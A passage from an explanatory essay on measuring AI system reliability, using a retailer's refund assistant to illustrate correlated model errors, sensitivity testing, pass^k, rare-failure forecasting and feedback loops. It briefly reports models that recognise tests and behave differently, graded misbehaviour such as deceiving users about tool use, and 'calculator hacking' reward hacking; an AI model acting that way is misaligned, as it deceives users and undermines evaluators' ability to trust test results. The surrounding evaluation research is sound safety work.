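Neither method found 23.7% of the errors in the final reports. The paper counts these as surviving undetected, but some may have disappeared. In a separate experiment with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final reports. A writer can remove an error by accident by leaving out an incorrect figure, so the chain removed some errors and made others harder to detect.

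Only 16.2% of errors survived when a check of the numbers ran after each agent and reported mistakes to the next one, compared with 58.4% when the same check ran only at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison is somewhat unfair because no agent corrected the errors that the final check reported. A system that returned a faulty report to the writer might do much better. The experiment also covered only financial figures and a single straight chain of agents.

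Adding more checks helped less than expected. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, the share that escaped all three would have been

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found, so together they raised the share caught from 75.4% to only 76.9%. The other 23.1% of errors escaped.

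### Different models, same mistakes

A model that checks another model's work may make the same errors, even if the two models are different. Suppose a retailer's assistant wrongly decides 1,000 of its 50,000 daily refund requests, and a different model reviews its decisions. If the second model misses 10% of the mistakes, 100 customers are affected. But if both models tend to misread the same messages and the second misses half the mistakes, 500 customers are affected.

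In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

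When language models choose the same wrong answer, the question may be part of the reason, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option was. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models. They measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since answers with shared patterns compress to a smaller size. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared failures, but it doesn't eliminate them.

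Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Confidence may not reveal these shared errors. In a small exploratory test with GPT-4.1 and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

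These errors can appear in many places at once without spreading between systems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of that gap is reasonable, because even independent employers would tend to reject poorly qualified applicants. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may make the same mistake.

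### Workarounds that hide the weakness

People often keep an unreliable system going by correcting its mistakes, which can make it look more reliable than it is. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes how this happens, based on work by the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker. A new technology raises expectations and adds complications. The people who use it develop workarounds, which managers don't see. The system seems to run smoothly from a distance until something happens that the workarounds can't handle, and others then call the failure human error.

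For example, programmers who use AI to write code may learn never to let it change the login system. They keep such rules to themselves while the amount of code they have to review keeps growing. When a flaw gets through, the company concludes that the reviewer should have caught it. Allspaw made up his AI examples to show how the pattern could play out, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. Meta's remark that the engineer could have made other checks resembles blaming the reviewer, but no public evidence shows that workarounds had hidden a problem at Meta.

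Workarounds can also make a small change look like a butterfly effect. Suppose the retailer's assistant makes 300 refund errors a day, and staff quietly correct up to 290 of them, so only 10 appear in the retailer's records. If a minor update raises the total to 330, 40 appear. The assistant makes only 10% more errors, but complaints quadruple because the staff can't correct any more.

### Would another trigger have done the same?

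When a small fault triggers an accident, investigators can ask whether another trigger would soon have had the same effect. If so, an underlying weakness in the system explains more than the fault does, and removing the fault would only have postponed the accident.

The expected delay depends on how often possible triggers occur. Suppose the retailer makes 20 changes a month to its systems, and each has a 5% chance of setting off a runaway series of refunds. That averages one incident a month, so preventing one bad change delays the next incident by about a month. If the chance per change were 1 in 10,000, the average wait would be 500 months, or almost 42 years, and preventing one bad change would matter much more.

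The drinks manufacturer's case seems to fit the first situation, if CNBC's account is right. Companies often change their labels, and almost any new design might have confused the system. The main weakness was that the system could order cans without limit.

The accident at Knight happened that morning because one server did not get the new code, which reused an old switch. This trigger was unusual, since a missed server would have done no harm if the new code had not reused the switch. But much of the accident's size came from the lack of a working limit on orders, and with no such limit, many other software faults could also have caused huge losses.

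The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is harder to judge. The same fund company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year without a crash. That time it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May, so the way the program sold mattered. But US government bonds had a flash crash in October 2014 and the British pound had one in October 2016, with different triggers, which suggests that fast automated markets share a weakness.

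Outsiders can't tell how much the AI agent contributed to the Meta incident. If a single employee could expose the same data by following any bad advice, a colleague's wrong answer might have done the same. The agent matters more if its answer persuaded the employee to skip a check they would normally have made. Meta could find out by looking for earlier near misses and by testing, with dummy data, whether other mistaken changes would open the same access.

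## How can testers measure sensitivity?

Suppose the retailer adds "Be concise" to its assistant's instructions, and the assistant then refuses a refund it approved the day before. The new line may be responsible, or the assistant may have been approving that request only nine times out of ten before the change. To find out, testers first repeat the unchanged test to learn how much its results vary. They then change one thing, repeat the changed test, and compare the two sets of results.

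### The background variation

A steady total score can hide large variation in individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times. The agent's overall score averaged 67 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that when researchers repeated 50 tasks, the results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model, while the average score across all tasks barely moved. High first scores tended to fall on the repeat, and low ones tended to rise. This happens whenever luck affects results, and it can mislead a tester who reruns only the failures, because some will pass the second time and raise the total even though the system is no better.

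The retailer should do the background runs under the same conditions as the changed ones. Server load and the date in the system prompt can affect answers, so it should alternate between the two versions instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. It should also reset its test database before each run, because a refund the assistant pays in one run may make the same request invalid in the next.

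### Comparing two groups of runs

Suppose the assistant approves a refund in nine of ten runs with the old instructions and five of ten with the new ones. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The tester randomly splits all 20 results into two groups of ten and repeats this many times. A gap of four or more approvals appears in about 14% of the splits, so the evidence against the new instructions is weak. With 18 approvals in 20 runs under the old instructions and 10 in 20 under the new ones, the figure falls to about 1.4%.

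It is harder to compare answers in free text, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text, and calculate how similar the answers are in pairs. Pairs of original answers show the background variation. Pairs of one original and one changed answer show what the change adds.
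3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ.
4. Use a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

Ten answers to each prompt give 45 background pairs and 100 mixed pairs. The method doesn't need access to the model's internal values, so it also works on a model that a company rents.

Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a medical question and told it to act as a member of various professions. Its answers changed significantly for professions unrelated to medicine, but not for medical ones. In another experiment, about 5% of rewordings significantly changed GPT-3.5's answers, but a 5% significance threshold would be expected to produce that many false alarms even if rewording had no effect. The rate for GPT-4 was 15%, but it varied too much between repeats of the experiment to show that GPT-4 is more sensitive.

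The 2024 paper's main text describes a permutation test that shuffles the similarities, while its appendix describes one that shuffles the answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), a later account of the method, pools the answers. This is better because each answer appears in many pairs, so 45 similarities are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. The later paper also warns that a non-significant result doesn't prove that the two prompts produce the same range of answers. The similarity measure may have missed a difference. An embedding could rate "You can return these shoes" and "You can't return these shoes" as very similar, so the retailer should compare refund decisions directly.

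Even a significant difference doesn't show that the content of an edit matters, so the retailer should also try neutral edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses neutral edits as a baseline and also tests the direction of changes. If the retailer added "I'm a student" to some messages and "I'm a gardener" to others, the direction test would show whether mentioning student status lowers refunds or only makes them change more often.

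### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed for each version depends on the background variation and on the smallest difference worth detecting:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the total score across identical runs, and δ is the smallest difference testers want to detect. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

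If σ is 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same figures for their study of software agents. Each run is one pass through the entire test set, so with 500 tasks and two versions, 9 runs each amount to 9,000 attempts and 36 runs each to 36,000. A 95% chance of detecting the 2-point difference would take 15 runs of each version.

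Testers have to estimate σ from their own background runs, and ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7, and detecting a 2-point difference could take from 4 to 29 runs.

More runs also can't make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the uncertainty of an average score for M tasks with N runs each:

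variance of the average = (B + W/N) / M

B is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so B is 0.083 and W is 0.167. Running 20 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. Running 100 tasks four times each also takes 400 attempts, but the standard error is only 3.5 points. Even unlimited repeats of the 20 tasks would only reduce their standard error to 6.5 points, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the requests customers send.

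This matters most when the retailer wants to know how well the assistant will do in general. If the retailer compares two versions on the same tasks, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but it still needs to run each task several times to learn which ones are unstable.

### Success at least once or every time

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If c of m test runs succeeded, the estimates are

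pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the assistant handled a request correctly in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. Only one choice contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. In 35 of the choices all three runs succeeded, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%.

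Cubing a measured success rate of 70% to estimate pass^3 gives 34%, which is too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that a measured success rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and raising it to a power increases the overestimates more than it reduces the underestimates. Testers should also calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If an assistant always solves one task and never solves another, its average pass^3 is 50%, but cubing its average success rate gives 12.5%.

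The choice between the two measures depends on what happens after a failure. Programmers who can run automatic checks on three attempts and keep one that works should use pass@3. The retailer should use pass^3 for refunds, because three customers with the same valid request should all get their money.

The two measures can differ widely. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report that an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of them on every attempt.

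Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. Training raised the model's average success rate, but pass@5 did not differ significantly between the two versions, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training apparently made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and taught it few new ones. A tester who looked only at pass@20 would have missed the improvement in average success rate.

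### Inconsistent agents and uneven tasks

Two agents can both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by tossing a coin on each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) tells them apart by measuring how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

It is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the coin-tosser. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calculated it for agents answering questions from GAIA, the test of general assistants, with 64 runs per question. The table shows the results for the hardest questions, with W worked out from the other figures.

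| Model with web search | Accuracy | Variance between questions (B) | Variance between runs (W) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret its higher ICC as evidence that it was more consistent. Its ICC was higher because some questions were easy for it and others hard, while GPT-4o failed almost everything and so had little room to vary. A low ICC can likewise mean that the tasks are about equally difficult. Testers should therefore report W alongside the ICC, as the researchers recommend. They found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

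Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure an agent's consistency on each task separately. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Seven successes in ten give a score of 0.16. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found low consistency even in the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this doesn't necessarily make them better, since an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score.

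The instability is often confined to a few tasks. For one model in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the ICC was 0.78. The typical task hardly varied between repeats, but the tasks that did vary had a standard deviation of 0.35 on average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests extra runs for tasks whose results vary or where mistakes have greater consequences. This is a sensible use of a limited budget if each task still counts only once in the average.

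### When nobody knows the correct answer

The retailer can't write a model answer for every message a customer might send. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking whether the answers to related inputs fit together. The retailer could check three relations:

- If two customers with identical orders ask for a return in different words, they should get the same decision.
- If the price paid for an item rises from £40 to £60 and nothing else changes, the refund should not fall.
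- If the assistant accepts a return 20 days after delivery, it should also accept the same return after 10 days.

If two answers break a relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because an assistant that wrongly refuses every return still satisfies the first and third relations. The retailer therefore also needs some cases with known answers.

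Rewording tests also need to account for background variation. If the assistant approves a valid request 90% of the time, 18% of pairs of runs with identical wording will disagree (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A rewording test with 18% disagreement would then show no effect of wording. If the new wording lowered the approval rate to 70%, 34% of pairs would disagree, and the 16 points above the background would be due to the wording.

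### Cases that a new version breaks

A higher average can hide requests that used to work and no longer do. Milletarì and Kundu compare the Qwen model's results on each of 507 tasks before and after training. Its success rate rose on 291 tasks, stayed the same on 90 and fell on 126, about a quarter of the total, even though the average improved in all five kinds of business they simulated.

Many of those declines may be due to chance. If two versions each solve a task half the time and testers run each version 20 times, the two will have the same number of successes only about 13% of the time. The new version will therefore seem worse on around 44% of such tasks, even though the success rate hasn't changed. In the Qwen comparison, 164 of the 417 changes were too large to attribute to chance by a standard statistical test, but the published counts don't show how many of those were declines.

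McNemar's test shows whether a version fixes significantly more cases than it breaks. If b is the number of newly solved cases and c the number of newly broken ones, testers calculate

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time if fixing and breaking were equally likely. If the retailer's new version fixes 40 cases and breaks 20, the result is 400/60, or 6.7, which is good evidence of an overall improvement. But if 10 of the 20 broken cases now send a refund to the wrong customer, the retailer shouldn't release the version.

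Testers should examine each case that passed with the old version but fails with the new one, and run it again with both. Rerunning only the new version would let some real faults pass by luck. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs start and keeping the measures separate, so that a gain in speed or politeness can't offset a rise in wrong payments.

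### Choosing realistic changes

To learn what ordinary customers will experience, the retailer should base its test changes on real messages, with personal details removed. Customers make typing errors, paste in whole emails and mention two orders at once. If 3% of real messages contain a pasted email, about 3% of the test messages should too. The retailer can test rare but costly situations separately, so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary use.

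The assistant's tools also behave differently from day to day. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. The faults and format changes had little effect on most models, but rewording hurt some of them considerably. Some tasks involved airline customer service, and the rewordings, written by GPT-4o, may be tidier than real customers' messages. The robustness score is a ratio of average accuracies, so it is still perfect if rewording fixes as many cases as it breaks.

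Errors in the test itself, such as a scoring program that accepts only one format or a wrong answer key, can look like sensitivity. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

Unclear instructions can have the same effect. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made the success criteria explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Real customers are often vague, so the retailer should keep some vague requests in its test set and count a sensible clarifying question as a correct response.

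### The cost of combinations

Changing one thing at a time shows which change had an effect, but it misses faults that appear only when two things change at once. The assistant might handle a discount code correctly and a foreign currency correctly, but miscalculate the refund when an order has both. Similarly, most of the rewordings that misled Qwen3-32B did so under only one ordering of the answer options.

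Testing every combination soon requires too many attempts. Ten features that a message can have or lack produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Running each combination nine times on each of 500 tasks would take about 4.6 million attempts, nearly the number of messages the assistant handles in a day. Testing a plain message and each feature separately takes 11 set-ups and 49,500 attempts.

Testers can look for faults caused by pairs of features with fewer tests if they put several features into each message. For ten features, six well-chosen combinations cover every pair in all four forms: both present, both absent, and each one without the other. If one of the six fails, the testers have to remove features one by one to find the cause. This method can still miss a fault that occurs only when three features appear together.

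Testing many changes also produces more false alarms. If 20 harmless changes each have a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. Detecting a real effect then takes more runs, so it is better to test a few likely changes thoroughly than to spread the runs over a long list.

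### A new model needs new measurements

The same change can help one model and harm another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to 0 on three open-weight models and used arithmetic whose results don't depend on how requests are batched. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. When they made cosmetic changes to the computer environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became significantly less dependable, while Kimi 2.5 was hardly affected.

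A measured sensitivity therefore applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools. When the retailer switches to a new model, it can reuse its test messages and relations, but it has to measure the background variation again. It should do this while the old model is still available, so that it can run the two side by side. It should also save the result of every run, because a stored average won't show which cases the new model has broken.

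## How can testers look for rare failures and feedback effects before release?

A fault that affects one message in 100,000 would harm 50 of the retailer's customers every day, but a test of 10,000 messages would miss it about 90% of the time. A feedback loop is even easier to miss, because a test that runs each conversation once never passes the results back into the system. Testers won't find every problem before a release, but they can work out how common a fault could be even if a test finds none, and they can look for harm before it happens in several ways.

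### Why people miss consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why actions have unexpected results. Each reason has a counterpart in testing.

People often don't know enough, sometimes because finding out would take more effort than it seems worth. A tester who has never seen a customer paste in a whole email won't test that case. People also make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. Testers do this when they reuse the old version's test set on a new model without asking whether the new model might fail in new ways.

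Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" describes people who want one result so much that they ignore other consequences. The retailer would be doing this if it told the assistant to keep conversations short and then measured only their length. Basic values can have a similar effect, because people who consider an action right in itself may not ask what else it will do. For example, a team that believes in strict identity checks might never test how many honest customers the checks lock out.

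Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer, which encouraged them to organize and so helped prevent that outcome. Testers make a related mistake when they treat people's behaviour as fixed. If the retailer measures the rate of false claims under its old rules and then announces instant refunds, the announcement may prompt false claims from people who would never have tried one before.

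### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

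p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 1,500 of the assistant's 5 million daily messages. The true number may be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the retailer would need 15 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of messages.

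The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, an article on early medical trials, gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 2,300 failures a day.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much when testing the assistant, because if the retailer's grading program misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 3,000 a day.

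The number of tests can also be misleading. Suppose the retailer wrote 100 cases and reworded each one 100 times. If the assistant's success on a case never depends on the wording, the retailer has run only 100 independent tests. The limit is then 3%, or 150,000 failures a day.

### When tests don't resemble use

The rule of three applies only to messages like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real messages contain a pasted email, but the test set has no such messages, and the assistant gets one in 20 of them wrong. The retailer would have 5,000 of these failures a day, more than three times the supposed limit.

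Current tests often fail to predict how AI systems perform in the real world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as described in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A larger test of the same kind would not solve that problem, since the model could recognize the extra questions too.

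OpenAI researchers tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

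When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. A set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such prompts are still useful for finding out what a model does under pressure, but they seem to be poor at predicting which misbehaviours will become more common.

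The replayed conversations predicted the rates themselves less accurately. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but this comparison favours them because it includes only categories where the assumption was wrong.

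The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. At its scale, the retailer would expect 85 cases a day and get 1,760.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the test environment, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The retailer would therefore need a realistic copy of its order database and a sample of real messages.

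Signs that a model suspected a test were also about as rare in the replayed conversations as in real ones, and far rarer than in traditional tests. But the study left out business customers and companies that connect to the model through their own software, so it doesn't directly cover a service like the retailer's assistant. Each replay also stops after one new reply, so it can't show how customers would react.

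### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply. For a particular harmful text, testers can calculate this probability exactly by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. The probability is useful even if it is one in a billion and the text never appears during testing.

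The researchers convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test. The researchers call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that often describes the largest values in big samples.

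Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 messages and calculates how likely each one is to make the assistant pay a refund to a stranger. If the exponent of the probability halves each time the messages become ten times rarer, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², the results form a straight line on the scale above.

| How rare a message this risky is | Chance of a wrong payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
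| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the retailer tested each of the 1,000 messages once, it would almost certainly see no wrong payment. Yet the assistant would receive about 50 messages a day that each had at least a one-in-ten chance of causing one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

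Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, but the retailer's messages in a day number 5,000 times the 1,000 test prompts. The line also depends on only ten scores, so a different sample of prompts can change it considerably.

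### Where the line breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, that the forecasts were too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested. They used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word.

A forecast can fail because the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. In an experiment with a secret password, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts much more dangerous than the rest. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts, and no method of extending it can reveal the dangerous ones. A forecast can also fail because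 the tail curves instead of following a straight line.

The earlier forecasts may have done better because Jones and colleagues had one AI model write all the requests about a given substance, which probably made the requests more alike than real users' messages are.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large set representing real use, and penalized the model for the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version that hardly changed the model reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and the method can only prepare a model for the kinds of prompts included in training.

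Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tackled a different weakness. The probability of one exact text is easy to calculate, but a model can express the same harmful answer in many ways. Testers could sample thousands of replies to each prompt and count the harmful ones, at great expense. Angell and colleagues instead made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal values, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for the change. Each harmful reply counts by the ratio

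probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives rare harmful replies by sampling from an unsafe version of it and weighting each harmful reply by how much less likely the original is to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is a thousandth as likely to give each of those replies. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original would probably have produced no harmful replies in 500 attempts. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

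The study also shows that asking a question only once can miss rare harmful answers. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions once each at temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they asked each question 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. However, an AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a tiny error rate could inflate the second figure. If a judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply in about 63% of sets of 10,000.

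Rewording a request also had a large effect. In one case, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who measured only the original wording would have concluded that the request was safe.

Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst case among the rest, and report that the predictions were reliable. This was easier than predicting the risk of new questions, because almost every original question had rewordings in both groups. Their method also requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that rent a model usually don't have, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning.

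### Testing for a loop

None of these forecasts can reveal a feedback loop, because they treat each message as independent of the assistant's earlier replies. To look for one, testers can start by drawing every path from an output to a later input.

Suppose the assistant passes the cases it can't solve to staff. Customers still waiting the next morning write again, and some of their messages open a second case about the same problem, which adds to the staff queue.

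The next step is to estimate the strength of each link. Suppose that past records show 25 duplicate cases for every 100 cases left overnight, and that staff can clear 200 more cases a day than customers newly open. Then

tomorrow's queue = 1.25 × (today's queue − 200)

The retailer can simulate many days from slightly different starting queues. A queue of exactly 1,000 cases stays at 1,000, but one that starts at 990 is empty after three weeks, and one that starts at 1,010 exceeds 9,000 after 30 days. A one-day trial would show almost nothing, because the shorter queue would shrink by two or three cases and the longer one would grow by the same amount.

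The tipping point depends heavily on the estimated strength of the link. It rises from 1,000 to about 1,530 with 15 duplicates per 100 waiting cases, and falls to about 770 with 35. If the retailer can't tell which duplicate rate is right, it should keep the queue well below 770.

Past records can easily give the wrong figure. Queues are long at Christmas, but customers also write more then for other reasons, so comparing busy and quiet days would make the link between queue length and messages look too strong. The retailer would learn more from days when the queue grew because staff were ill. It should also add random variation to the number of new cases and run the simulation several hundred times. If the final queues fall into two groups, one near zero and one very large, the system has a tipping point even if the average looks acceptable. Like the policing simulations, this one is only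 as reliable as its assumptions.

### Simulated customers

Testers often have a language model play the customer, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. They can then test whole conversations and estimate how customers would react to a new version before anyone has used it. But simulated customers differ from real ones in ways that matter when testing for feedback loops.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for AI agents. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, who also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people said when they were dissatisfied. The benchmark's automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task was unrelated to how people judged the quality of the service. *Lost in Simulation*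 (2026) likewise describes simulated users as more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions.

A test with simulated customers who are too patient could seriously underestimate a loop that depends on impatience. If they opened only 10 duplicate cases per 100 waiting, the calculated tipping point would be a queue of 2,200 instead of 1,000. The retailer can check for this by running the simulated customers against its current assistant and comparing the results with its real records. If the simulated customers write back less often than real ones did, the retailer should correct the simulated link between waiting and duplicate cases before using it to judge the new version.

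### Tracing one refund

Statistical methods estimate how often something goes wrong, but not how it happens. The engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and John Thomas describe the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

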